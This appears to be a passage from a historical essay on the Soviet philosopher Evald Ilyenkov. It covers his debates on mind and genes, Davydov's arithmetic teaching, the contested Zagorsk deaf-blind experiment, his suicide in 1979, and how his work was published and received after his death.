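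The story is funny, but it mixes two claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first is a prediction that machines will fail when they meet a contradiction or a really new problem, because they can only remove the difficulty, not think it through. The second is that thinking is a social activity, in which a machine could take part only as a tool.

The prediction has held up badly. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, 2026). The claim about what thinking is remains in dispute, since someone who accepts it can acknowledge the proof and still deny that the machine was thinking.

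### Mind and brain

In 1968 Dubrovsky, the critic of Ilyenkov's theory of the ideal, raised the question of how much the brain explains if it is only an organ that people use to think. He did so in an article against Ilyenkov and Mikhailov in *Voprosy filosofii*, and Ilyenkov replied in the same journal that year. In *К 50-летию дискуссии с Э.В. Ильенковым по проблеме идеального*, Dubrovsky (2023) wrote that his opponents had dismissed the question of how mental events are related to brain events as a positivist pseudo-problem, and had denied that genes play any part in forming a personality.

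Dubrovsky gives the example of a man seeing the face of a woman he knows. The image exists for him only as long as a certain pattern of activity continues in his brain, so Dubrovsky sees no reason not to ascribe it to the brain as well as to the man. Bakhurst has defended Ilyenkov by arguing that only persons think, and that a person's thoughts are wherever the person is, for instance in a library or a pub. Dubrovsky answers that nobody denies that persons think. He seems right that Bakhurst's argument does not answer his question. It may be a mistake to say that a brain recognises a friend, but one can still ask what happens in the brain when a person recognises one.

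The second disagreement was about whether genes help form personality. Ilyenkov said that social conditions form it "all 100 percent". Dubrovsky held that genes play a substantial part, though not the decisive one, and complained that his critics kept replacing "substantial" with "decisive". He pointed to studies of identical twins who grew up apart from birth and still had strikingly similar characters.

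Ilyenkov's best answer was a comparison from his manuscripts, which Maidansky (2019) includes in *Воспитание и природа*. Even a careful chemical analysis of the water at a river's source will not show where the river will flow, because its course depends on the land. In the same way, a child's course in life depends on the culture and the people the child meets. This is a good reply to anyone who tries to explain a person's life by their genes, but it doesn't explain why twins in different surroundings should turn out alike.

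He also had a moral reason for the figure. Bakhurst and Padden (1991) explain in *The Meshcheryakov Experiment* that he saw talk of inborn ability as an excuse for sorting children into the talented and the talentless, and for schools to blame biology for their own failures. Sharing that worry about schools doesn't require believing that genes have no effect on ability.

His last essay, "What is Personality?", written shortly before he died in 1979, gives a more defensible version of the idea. In a passage translated by Jacobs in *On the Soul*, he describes a personality as a "knot" tied in the network of relations between people who act together. Its body is therefore at least two human bodies, joined by the things they make and use. He borrowed an example from a footnote in *Capital*, in which Peter comes to know himself as a man by seeing himself in Paul. This is an account of what a personality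 is, and it is compatible with Dubrovsky's evidence, because Peter's genes may well affect how he behaves towards Paul.

### Davydov's arithmetic lessons

If children acquire their minds from other people, how adults teach them matters a great deal. Davydov based a method of teaching young schoolchildren on the ascent from the abstract to the concrete, and developed it with the psychologist Daniil Elkonin at an experimental school in Moscow from 1959. In *Types of Generalization in Instruction* (1972) he objected that ordinary lessons train children to notice what things have in common. Children who see three apples and then three pencils learn to call both groups "three", but not what a number is for.

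Davydov started from measurement instead. Before doing any arithmetic, children compare lengths, weights and volumes directly and write the results with letters, such as A > B. Then the teacher gives them a problem that direct comparison cannot solve, such as comparing the water in two differently shaped vessels. They have to use a third object, such as a cup, and count how many times the water in each vessel fills it. A number is now a relation between a quantity and a unit, so the same water measures eight small cups or four cups of twice the size. When the last cup is only partly full, the class has a reason to learn fractions.

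This follows Ilyenkov's method closely, since the children derive different kinds of number from one simple relation, as Marx derived money from exchange. If such lessons work, they support Davydov's view of how to introduce a concept, but they are not evidence for or against contradictions in things themselves.

### Learning to use a spoon

Ilyenkov found a more dramatic case of teaching at a boarding school for deaf-blind children that opened in Zagorsk in 1963. The psychologist Alexander Meshcheryakov, a fellow student of Ilyenkov's at Moscow University, directed the research there, and Ilyenkov joined it in 1967. Meshcheryakov had learned his methods from Ivan Sokolyansky, who had taught deaf-blind children in Ukraine since the 1920s, survived two arrests, and lost most of his pupils in the war.

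Ilyenkov valued the work because it was slow. A sighted, hearing child picks up most human habits by imitation, and nobody notices how. At Zagorsk the teachers had to pass on each ability by hand, so an observer could follow every step. Alexei Leontiev, who headed the university's psychology faculty, compared it to watching consciousness form in slow motion.

Meshcheryakov thought that a child first had to learn to do ordinary things with another person, and that language came later. He rejected the familiar story of Helen Keller, a deaf-blind American, in which her mind wakes when she grasps that the letters spelled into her hand mean "water".

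He described how the teachers began with a girl called Nina, who was at least four years old and completely passive. They poured the first spoonful of food into her mouth but held back the second until she had gripped the food with her upper lip and teeth. Later she had to suck the food in, then respond when the spoon touched her lower lip, and then notice it by its warmth or smell before it touched her. Bakhurst and Padden point out that a single paragraph of his book covers weeks or months of such work.

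The child held the spoon only after this. Alexander Suvorov (2015), a former pupil of the school who became a psychologist, explains this stage in *Уроки Загорского эксперимента в контексте тифлосурдопсихологии*. The teacher puts the spoon in the child's hand and moves the hand through the whole action, from plate to mouth. The child may push the spoon away and lower their face to the plate. When the child eventually tries to finish the movement alone, the teacher must relax the guiding hand at once. The child then takes over the rest of the action, working back from its end to its beginning. Ilyenkov warned teachers that crushing this first effort would produce an easily managed robot instead of a personality.

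Speech grew out of the same routine. In a manuscript called "Poem about the Spoon", Ilyenkov wrote that in the beginning was not the Word but the spoon. A child who could do only part of a task needed help with the difficult part, and so had to communicate with the teacher. The first gestures copied the actions themselves. A cupped hand raised to the mouth meant drinking, and hands moving up from ankle to waist meant putting on trousers. Teachers then added Russian words, spelled into the child's palm, and later braille and school lessons.

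The method is the best-supported part of the story because Meshcheryakov recorded it child by child. His records show that shared activity can prepare a child for language. Whether it creates a mind where there was none depends on what the child could do beforehand, which was the subject of a long and bitter quarrel.

### The four students

Four of the school's pupils, Suvorov, Sergei Sirotkin, Natalia Korneeva and Yuri Lerner, studied psychology at Moscow University. In February 1975 Ilyenkov prepared a talk about the deaf-blind for their faculty, twenty years after the university had barred him from teaching philosophy. The four graduated in 1977 and, on Ilyenkov's initiative, joined the Institute of General and Pedagogical Psychology, which Davydov directed. They worked there in Mikhailov's laboratory.

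Someone in an audience once asked Suvorov how his mind could have developed if, as materialists say, everything in the mind comes through the senses. He replied that he and his friends did see and hear, with the eyes of all their friends and of all humankind. Ilyenkov loved this answer and retold it in an essay.

He went much further in the party journal *Kommunist* in 1977. He wrote that deaf-blindness could leave a child without any sign of a human mind. In such a child "there is no mind at all", and a teacher had to build one because it does not arise by itself. He named the four graduates as examples of what Soviet science could do about this. In a newspaper interview that November, he said that deaf-blind people who had had "neither psyche nor self-consciousness" had become highly educated.

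The four had in fact lost their sight and hearing at different ages, as Sorokin, Darinskaya, Molodtsova and colleagues (2024), in *Загорский эксперимент и судьба ученого*, set out:

| Student | Sight | Hearing | Age on entering the Zagorsk school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Suvorov | failed by the age of 4 | failed by 9 | 10 or 11 |
| Yuri Lerner | lost at 4 | lost at 7 | 17 |
| Natalia Korneeva | impaired after an illness at 2½ | began to fail after 11 | 13 |
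| Sergei Sirotkin | lost at 5 | poor from birth | 14 |

None of the four was both deaf and blind from birth. Each had been able to see or hear for several years, and had learned to speak, before coming to Zagorsk. Dubrovsky adds that two kept some hearing and the other two some sight, and that Suvorov and Lerner travelled around Moscow alone on public transport.

Dubrovsky says he believed the official story until one of the students' teachers showed him records from the Institute of Defectology, where Meshcheryakov had his laboratory. He began to tell his own classes about the records. The university's party committee then received an anonymous denunciation with a covering letter from the journal *Kommunist*. In 1980 the journal published an article that accused him of revising Marxism and described the students as blind and deaf from birth. He kept his post only because an editor with party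 connections defended him.

The critics could speak freely in February 1988, at a conference that Dubrovsky organised. The main speakers were Sirotkin, one of the four deaf-blind students, and E. K. Shakenova, a specialist on deaf-blindness. They accused Ilyenkov of treating a deaf-blind child as a blank slate for an all-powerful teacher, and of hiding facts that did not fit. Shakenova had published a story in 1977 in which the students listened to symphonies and looked at cars. According to the two speakers, Ilyenkov was furious, demanded that the students break with her, and tried to stop Suvorov travelling alone. They also said the students had been threatened with losing their degrees and their jobs in Moscow. Sirotkin concluded that Ilyenkov had knowingly concealed facts to keep his theory pure. The director of the Institute of Defectology endorsed their report, and a former instructor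 at Zagorsk said he had never seen a child there with no mind at all.

Sirotkin's testimony deserves weight because he was there, but he was also a party to the quarrel. The Institute was not neutral either, because Meshcheryakov had often clashed with its management.

In 1970, before the four had reached the university, the biologist Alexander Malinovsky raised another objection, which does not depend on anyone having been dishonest. If a deaf-blind child really does show no interest in the world, the reason may be that human beings have no inborn drive to explore, as Ilyenkov thought. But it may also be that the child has such a drive and that years of darkness, silence and frustration have suppressed it. The teacher would then be restoring the drive, not creating it. Patient teaching would help in either case, so its success does not show which explanation is right. Bakhurst and Padden,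 who admire Ilyenkov, accept this objection and call his argument weak.

Maidansky accepts part of it too. He grants that no experiment could have settled the matter, and that all four had become persons before they lost their sight and hearing. He also admits that the school never brought any child from "zero" to the highest levels of culture. But he defends Ilyenkov's meaning and his honesty. Ilyenkov used "mind" to mean the ability to find one's way among things and look for what one needs. In this sense a newborn baby has no mind either, and Ilyenkov once told an audience of geneticists that a baby was "a piece of meat". Maidansky notes that on Spinoza's view, where mental life begins with feeling, there would be no zero. The definition makes the claim less shocking, but it does not justify what Ilyenkov said about the four, who had walked, talked and played like other children.

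Maidansky compares Ilyenkov to Newton, who ignored disturbances in order to describe motion in a straight line, which nobody ever observes. The comparison is imperfect because Ilyenkov named four people as examples of what he described, while Newton did not present any actual object as an example of such motion.

The defenders have a better case on the charge of concealment. Meshcheryakov (1974) published the four students' medical histories in his book, and its English version, *Awakening to Life*, says plainly that deaf-blindness usually results from an illness. Ilyenkov wrote in a youth magazine in 1975 that illness had struck all four in childhood, and he told a meeting at the Institute of Philosophy that two of them were not totally deaf-blind. None of the passages that Dubrovsky quotes from him describes the four as deaf-blind from birth. Yet the magazine article also says that the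 illness took their sight and hearing at the same time, when the two losses were in fact years apart. His popular articles would have given readers a false idea of how the students began.

Bakhurst and Padden explain the exaggeration by the conditions of Soviet publishing. Meshcheryakov wanted a research centre but could not get the money, and no journal in the 1970s would have printed an article about his work unless it celebrated a triumph of Soviet science. These conditions make the exaggeration understandable, but they are a weaker excuse for the pressure Sirotkin described, if his account is accurate.

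In two 2013 articles on the history of the experiment, which Dubrovsky quotes at length, Yuri Pushchaev concluded that the published story did not match the facts, but that Ilyenkov had made a mistake rather than committed fraud. Ilyenkov and his friends believed that losing sight and hearing early was equivalent to being born without them, and they badly wanted the result to be true. Leontiev did say that a mind that had begun to form would quickly sink back to zero. But Sorokin and colleagues report that Meshcheryakov had stressed that this did not happen to the four. The assumption therefore failed in the cases that made the experiment famous, and Ilyenkov was close enough to Meshcheryakov to know it. Dubrovsky considers Pushchaev too lenient. Pushchaev's verdict fits the published articles, which mix candour with exaggeration, better than a charge of planned fraud does, but it does not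 account for what Sirotkin says happened in private.

Suvorov stayed loyal to Ilyenkov. He earned a doctorate in 1996 and taught as a professor until his death in 2024. In his 2015 lecture he openly called himself a blind man who had gone deaf late, and still maintained that the human mind forms "one hundred percent" during life. By this he meant chiefly that even curiosity has to be taught. He also acknowledged the school's limits, saying that many deaf-blind children grow up with only a primitive command of human culture because they have too few people to talk to. He blamed loneliness for this more than deaf-blindness. His explanation agrees with Ilyenkov's view that a mind needs other people, but it also means that the four graduates were exceptional and do not represent what the method usually achieved.

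The dispute over honesty drew attention away from a more useful criticism. Sirotkin and Shakenova also argued that the school had put too much effort into Russian words and had neglected the gestures that deaf-blind children invent among themselves, on which teachers could build further language. Bakhurst and Padden think this criticism deserved serious consideration, since Sokolyansky and Meshcheryakov had wrongly dismissed the sign languages of deaf people as primitive. Suvorov was not persuaded, and in 2015 he still called sign language a "bacillus" that children catch in boarding schools.

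## How did his career end, and how did his reputation grow after his death?

In February 1974 the Institute of Philosophy nominated Ilyenkov, who had just turned fifty, for the Order of the Red Banner of Labour. He never received it, and Illesh learned of the nomination only from the party archives, because the family had never talked about it. Kedrov resigned as director the same year, as a special audit of the Institute approached. His successor, Boris Ukraintsev, had orders to remove "revisionism", the party's word for tampering with Marxist doctrine, from the departments dealing with dialectical and historical materialism, including Ilyenkov's.

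Ilyenkov and Ukraintsev, the Institute's director, hated each other. Maidansky says that Ukraintsev and his team did their best to make Ilyenkov's life miserable, and that Ilyenkov fought back only with satire. He drew vicious cartoons of Ukraintsev for the Institute's wall newspaper and wrote a pamphlet that changed his name to "Upryamtsev" (from the Russian for "stubborn") and "Bezumtsev" (from the Russian for "mad").

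Early in 1976 the Institute's Scientific Council condemned a manuscript as revisionist and refused to approve it for publication, singling out Ilyenkov's contribution. The word "contribution" suggests a collective volume, and his piece was most probably "Dialectics of the Ideal", which he wrote in these years and which was not published in his lifetime. Lotz, who quotes Bakhurst on this, identifies the manuscript as *Dialectical Logic*, but that book had already been on sale for two years.

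That summer the authorities refused to let Zinoviev travel to Finland, and he complained to foreign journalists. The Institute appointed Ilyenkov, Oizerman and the editor of *Voprosy filosofii* to look into the matter. By the time a party meeting took up the case in December, Zinoviev had also published *The Yawning Heights*, a satire on Soviet life, in Switzerland. Ilyenkov told the meeting that his old friend had become anti-Soviet and had long ago exchanged Marx for the logician Rudolf Carnap. He also criticized the Institute, saying that it praised some departments to excess and hounded others, and that in such an abnormal atmosphere something was bound to happen. A colleague, Elez, replied that Zinoviev's book reminded him of Ilyenkov's own *On Idols and Ideals*. Ukraintsev, closing the meeting, called Zinoviev the tip of an iceberg and told people he did not name to stop flaunting their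 elitism.

Illesh stresses that her father, unlike Zinoviev in 1958, asked for no punishment. But at a meeting to decide whether to expel a man from the party, Ilyenkov called him anti-Soviet, and the vote to expel him was unanimous.

Ilyenkov gave his last public talk on 12 February 1979, at Davydov's seminar. According to *The last fight of the sixtier*, a memoir by people who were there, he argued with Anatoly Arsenyev about the place of history in psychology. The two had once written together about thinking machines.

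### His death

Ilyenkov took his own life on 21 March 1979, at 55. People who knew him and scholars who study him have stressed different reasons, and the evidence for each is uneven.

Historical Materialism links his death "directly" to his isolation among orthodox colleagues. The transcripts clearly show the hostility, but they cannot show what it meant to him three years later. Anatoly Butenko, a classmate from Moscow University, gave the most specific testimony. He told Lotz and other British visitors in September 1991 that Ilyenkov had been leading the opposition to Ukraintsev's reappointment and had despaired of stopping it. Butenko was recalling events from twelve years earlier, and Lotz, who recorded his account in her diary, cites no document that supports it.

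The pressure on Ilyenkov also came from a smaller group than the word "ostracism" suggests. Maidansky points out that the higher party authorities never pursued him, though they could easily have crushed him. *Kommunist* published his work in 1977, and the party's publishing house, Politizdat, commissioned a book from him.

Many commentators regard the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, which ended the reforms of the Prague Spring, as the heaviest blow to Ilyenkov. In Tolstykh's *The Soviet Philosophy Drama* (1997), a book of discussions among people, most of whom had known him, Davydov says that all Ilyenkov's acquaintances remembered how hard he took every serious political event. This makes it plausible that the invasion affected him deeply. But he lived for more than ten years after it, and in that time he finished *Dialectical Logic* and did most of his work with the deaf-blind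 students.

The evidence about the war is weaker. Klimova (2016), in *«I Didn't Say You "Good-bye"»*, quotes a letter from the front in which he compares the collapse of Germany to the end of Wagner's *Twilight of the Gods* and says the spectacle is so monstrous that one stops feeling like a person capable of emotion. She finds the letters literary and romantic, and they are better evidence of what he wanted to tell a young woman in 1945 than of how the war affected him later.

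Ilyenkov's health had given way under pressure as early as 1958, and his pupil Novokhatko said that Ilyenkov missed an international Hegel congress in Moscow in 1974 because Ukraintsev's campaign had exhausted him. Later writers describe him as depressed, and they may well be right, but they cite no medical record. He admitted in an early letter that loneliness drew him to drink, and Illesh recalls that Ilyenkov held only two sins against Zinoviev, insulting dialectics and giving up drinking. He evidently drank and saw little wrong with it, but neither remark shows what part alcohol played in his last years.

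His deaf-blind students mourned him openly. Suvorov wrote verses to him two days after his death and later wrote a verse dialogue called "The Focus of Pain". Maidansky told the socialist magazine Monthly Review that Korneeva named her daughter Evaldina.

### An editor's book and a slow recovery

Most of what Ilyenkov had been unable to publish came out over the next forty years:

| Year | Publication |
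|---|---|
| 1979 | A shortened version of the essay on the ideal, in *Voprosy filosofii* |
| 1980 | *Leninist Dialectics and the Metaphysics of Positivism* |
| 1988 | "Cosmology of the Spirit", in the magazine *Nauka i religiya* |
| 1991 | *Philosophy and Culture*, a large collection edited by Novokhatko |
| 2009 | The full "Dialectics of the Ideal" in Russian, followed in 2012 by Alex Levant's English translation |
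| from 2019 | Collected works, edited by Illesh and Maidansky, which had reached volume 7 by 2023 |

*Leninist Dialectics* needs to be read with the most caution. Politizdat had wanted a book for the seventieth anniversary of Lenin's *Materialism and Empirio-criticism*, an attack on Alexander Bogdanov and other Bolsheviks who had taken up the ideas of the physicist Ernst Mach. In the printed version, Ilyenkov argues that Lenin was right. He says Bogdanov's philosophy left its followers unable to understand contradictions or revolutions because it treated knowledge as a way of organising experience and society as a system to keep in balance. He argues that only dialectics could correct this.

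Ilyenkov left a draft of 159 pages and some inserts. His friend Grigory Vodolazov, who was to write the political chapters, had missed the deadline and asked for another year or two. After Ilyenkov's death, an editor at Politizdat cut the draft, added linking phrases and invented the title. Maidansky, who has compared the draft with the edited version, says the main idea almost disappeared. Ilyenkov believed that the Soviet Union and China were both building Bogdanov's kind of socialism, in which managers arrange people like parts of a machine. In one insert, he makes fun of the socialist Mars in Bogdanov's science-fiction novels. He also planned to add his pamphlet on Ukraintsev, whom he considered Bogdanov's modern heir.

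Maidansky admits that he did not see this in the printed book until he had read the papers. His reading depends on an unfinished draft, but the planned pamphlet supports it, since Ilyenkov would hardly have put his own director into a purely historical study. *Ilyenkov's cry from the heart* (2024) notes that readers often dismiss the book as mere polemic. The editor is partly to blame for that.

The collected works have restored other cuts. Soviet journals had removed the comparisons between Mao and Stalin from Ilyenkov's articles on Mao's philosophy. Maidansky thinks Ilyenkov wrote the articles to make those comparisons. The new material runs to about 1,000 pages, not counting the dissertations, and much of it consists of Ilyenkov's lectures, notes to himself and reviews of other people's theses. Maidansky expects nothing sensational in it, because Novokhatko had already published the most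 important manuscripts.

### Pupils and opponents in Russia

Russian philosophers lost interest in Marxism just as the manuscripts became available. Tolstykh complained that a 1994 philosophical encyclopaedia had no entries on Ilyenkov, Mamardashvili, Kopnin or Kedrov, and gave Soviet philosophy a single dismissive paragraph. A small group, supported by Lektorsky and Mikhailov, kept Ilyenkov's memory alive at the annual "Ilyenkov Readings", which Sergei Mareev and Gennady Lobastov had started. Mareev had come to meet Ilyenkov in 1972 with a finished dissertation on a theme from Ilyenkov's 1960 book, and in the 1990s he wrote the first book about Ilyenkov.

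Mareeva, a member of this circle, recalls in *E. Ilyenkov and «Ilyenkov School»* (2024) that the economist Alexander Buzgalin, who also counted himself a pupil of Ilyenkov, accused the Ilyenkovites of the 1990s of having become a sect that exchanged memories of its teacher. In her view, Maidansky changed this by insisting that the Readings discuss the weak points in Ilyenkov's thought as well as honour him. Maidansky and Naumenko, for instance, argued over the "thinking body".

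Mikhail Lifshits, a Marxist writer on art whom Ilyenkov's followers also admired, disagreed with him more fundamentally. Lifshits's pupils published his criticism in 1984, the year after he died. He denied that the ideal comes from human activity. He thought that nature already contains ideal forms, which people continue and reproduce. Mareeva regards this as a return to eighteenth-century materialism, in which the mind only contemplates the world. But Lifshits had found a real difficulty. If the forms of thought come from labour, something about the material must explain why some ways of working succeed and others fail, and Lifshits's theory at least offers an answer.

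Others of his generation left Marxism. Mamardashvili turned to the study of consciousness and Vladimir Bibler to a logic based on dialogue between cultures, and both still have followers.

Zinoviev did the most damage to Ilyenkov's reputation. He wrote in his memoirs that Ilyenkov had denounced him, and after his return from exile in 1999 he told an audience at Moscow University that there had been at least ten such denunciations. Illesh says some philosophy students later told her, with embarrassment, that their classmates took little interest in her father because they thought he had been an informer. She suspects Zinoviev called any written disagreement a denunciation, and she prints a page from her father's papers mocking Zinoviev's logic and challenging his admirers to name one problem he had solved. Illesh is defending her father, but it was up to Zinoviev to prove his accusations,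 and he gave no dates and produced no documents.

### Readers abroad

Some of Ilyenkov's first enthusiastic readers in Britain were Trotskyists. Progress, the Soviet foreign-language publisher, brought out *Dialectical Logic* in a cheap English edition in 1977. The Workers Revolutionary Party, whose leader Gerry Healy had studied dialectics for decades, recommended it to members and then had *Leninist Dialectics* translated. An American Trotskyist, David North, denounced the party for publishing a Soviet academic. This account comes from Lotz, who co-wrote a biography of Healy and is friendly to the party.

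Ilyenkov had a more lasting influence in the Nordic countries. Vesa Oittinen, then a student in Helsinki, found *Dialectical Logic* in a left-wing bookshop in 1975 and worked through it with a dictionary. His student union asked Moscow to send Ilyenkov to lecture but got Tiukhtin, a cybernetics enthusiast, who dismissed Ilyenkov as "such a speculative thinker!" In 1977 Oittinen posted Ilyenkov an article on Spinoza but got no reply. Maidansky found the article among Ilyenkov's papers four decades later.

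Psychologists came to Ilyenkov through activity theory, which grew out of the work of Lev Vygotsky and Leontiev and studies the mind through what people do together with tools. Many in this field use his ideas in their own work. The Danish psychologist Mariane Hedegaard met Davydov in Helsinki around 1980 and learned from him about the ascent from the abstract to the concrete, which she then used in her research on how schoolchildren form concepts. Seth Chaiklin, who works on physics teaching, has found Ilyenkov's definition of thinking as intelligent action with an object useful. He says he uses Ilyenkov's texts as a stepladder and is not an Ilyenkov scholar.

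English-speaking philosophers know Ilyenkov mainly through Bakhurst's *Consciousness and Revolution in Soviet Philosophy* (1991). Oittinen organised an international symposium in Helsinki in 1999, and another in 2012 on Spinoza in Soviet thought. At the 2012 symposium, students and British activists founded the International Friends of Ilyenkov. Even so, in 2013 the publisher of a volume edited by Levant and Oittinen, which contained Ilyenkov's *Dialectics of the Ideal*, described his tradition as largely outside contemporary Western theory.

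In *The Heart of the Matter* (2023), Bakhurst related the ideas of Ilyenkov and Vygotsky to those of Western philosophers. Lotz (2025), reviewing the book, notes that Bakhurst stops halfway through to ask why anyone should dwell on Ilyenkov when neuroscience and the philosophy of mind have moved on so far since his death.

The centenary of Ilyenkov's birth fell on 18 February 2024, two days after the opposition leader Alexei Navalny died in a Russian prison colony. Jacobs and Küpper (2024), in *Philosopher of the Ideal*, say that this news overshadowed what little attention the anniversary got in Russia. They add that new translations and studies were appearing in countries from Sweden to Peru. Russian scholars did mark the centenary in their journals, with Mareeva's article as one example. Jacobs and Küpper helped to organise a conference in Berlin that May. The International Friends of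 Ilyenkov were still meeting in 2026, when a speaker argued that Hegel's philosophy is not fundamentally a philosophy of language and asked what follows for Ilyenkov.

Recent readers often come to Ilyenkov through an interest in artificial intelligence. Jacobs and Küpper find his warnings about it highly relevant. Kobylin (2025), in *The Annoying Companion of the Cosmic Sovereign*, reads the Black Box story together with "Cosmology of the Spirit" and relates both to present-day visions of catastrophe. He notices that the machines in the story deny, in the tone of Soviet lectures against religion, that humans created them. Ilyenkov is therefore mocking those who have thrown off their masters, which is odd for a Marxist. Kobylin attributes this to Ilyenkov's almost religious faith in humanity, whose task in the "Cosmology" is to renew the universe. This is a good interpretation of the two texts,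 but it does not support Ilyenkov's forecast of what machines would be unable to do.

### Claims about his importance

Bakhurst has called Ilyenkov one of the most significant philosophers of the Soviet era, perhaps the most significant. Some praise goes beyond the evidence. Jacobs and Küpper write that the idea of tacit knowledge owes a great deal to him, but the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had set it out in English by 1958, when Ilyenkov was hardly known outside Russia and Italy. Tolstykh, a friend, warned in 1997 against making Ilyenkov a cult figure, which he thought Ilyenkov would have hated. Legends had already grown up around the Theses, and Menshikova values Illesh's archival work as a change from the many memoirs about Soviet philosophy.

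His politics also make it hard to see him as a rebel. *E. V. Ilyenkov and the struggle for genuine Marxism* (Mikhel, 2022) presents him as a freethinker, and within philosophy he was one. But he revered Lenin, and according to Maidansky the views of the liberal dissidents were completely alien to him. Maidansky adds that Ilyenkov regarded Stalinism and Maoism as ugly and inhuman, yet as a necessary stage of communism in countries without a developed capitalism. If he believed Stalinism was necessary, he had little reason to ask whether Lenin's own decisions had helped to cause it.

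Klimova objects to the way Ilyenkov argued, and accuses him of sophistry in his 1968 reply to Dubrovsky. There he suggested that Dubrovsky wanted to sort babies by their genes into future musicians, cosmonauts and dressmakers. He then conceded that Dubrovsky might deny this, but demanded to know what else such research could be for. Klimova also thinks that the passion with which he argued did more than some of his ideas to set his writing apart from the grey official prose of his time.

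His hostility to formal logic also weakened his legacy in logic. He hoped that dialectical logic would become a working science, but Mareeva reports that none of his followers now studies its categories and that only Mareev seriously continued his work on the method of *Capital*. Psychologists and teachers have made more use of his ideas than logicians have.

Mareeva lists Zinoviev, Mamardashvili and Bibler alongside Ilyenkov as outstanding philosophers of the Thaw. She sets the other three apart because they were not really Marxists, which leaves Lifshits as Ilyenkov's main rival. Ilyenkov's claim to first place is therefore much stronger among Soviet Marxists than among Soviet philosophers as a whole.
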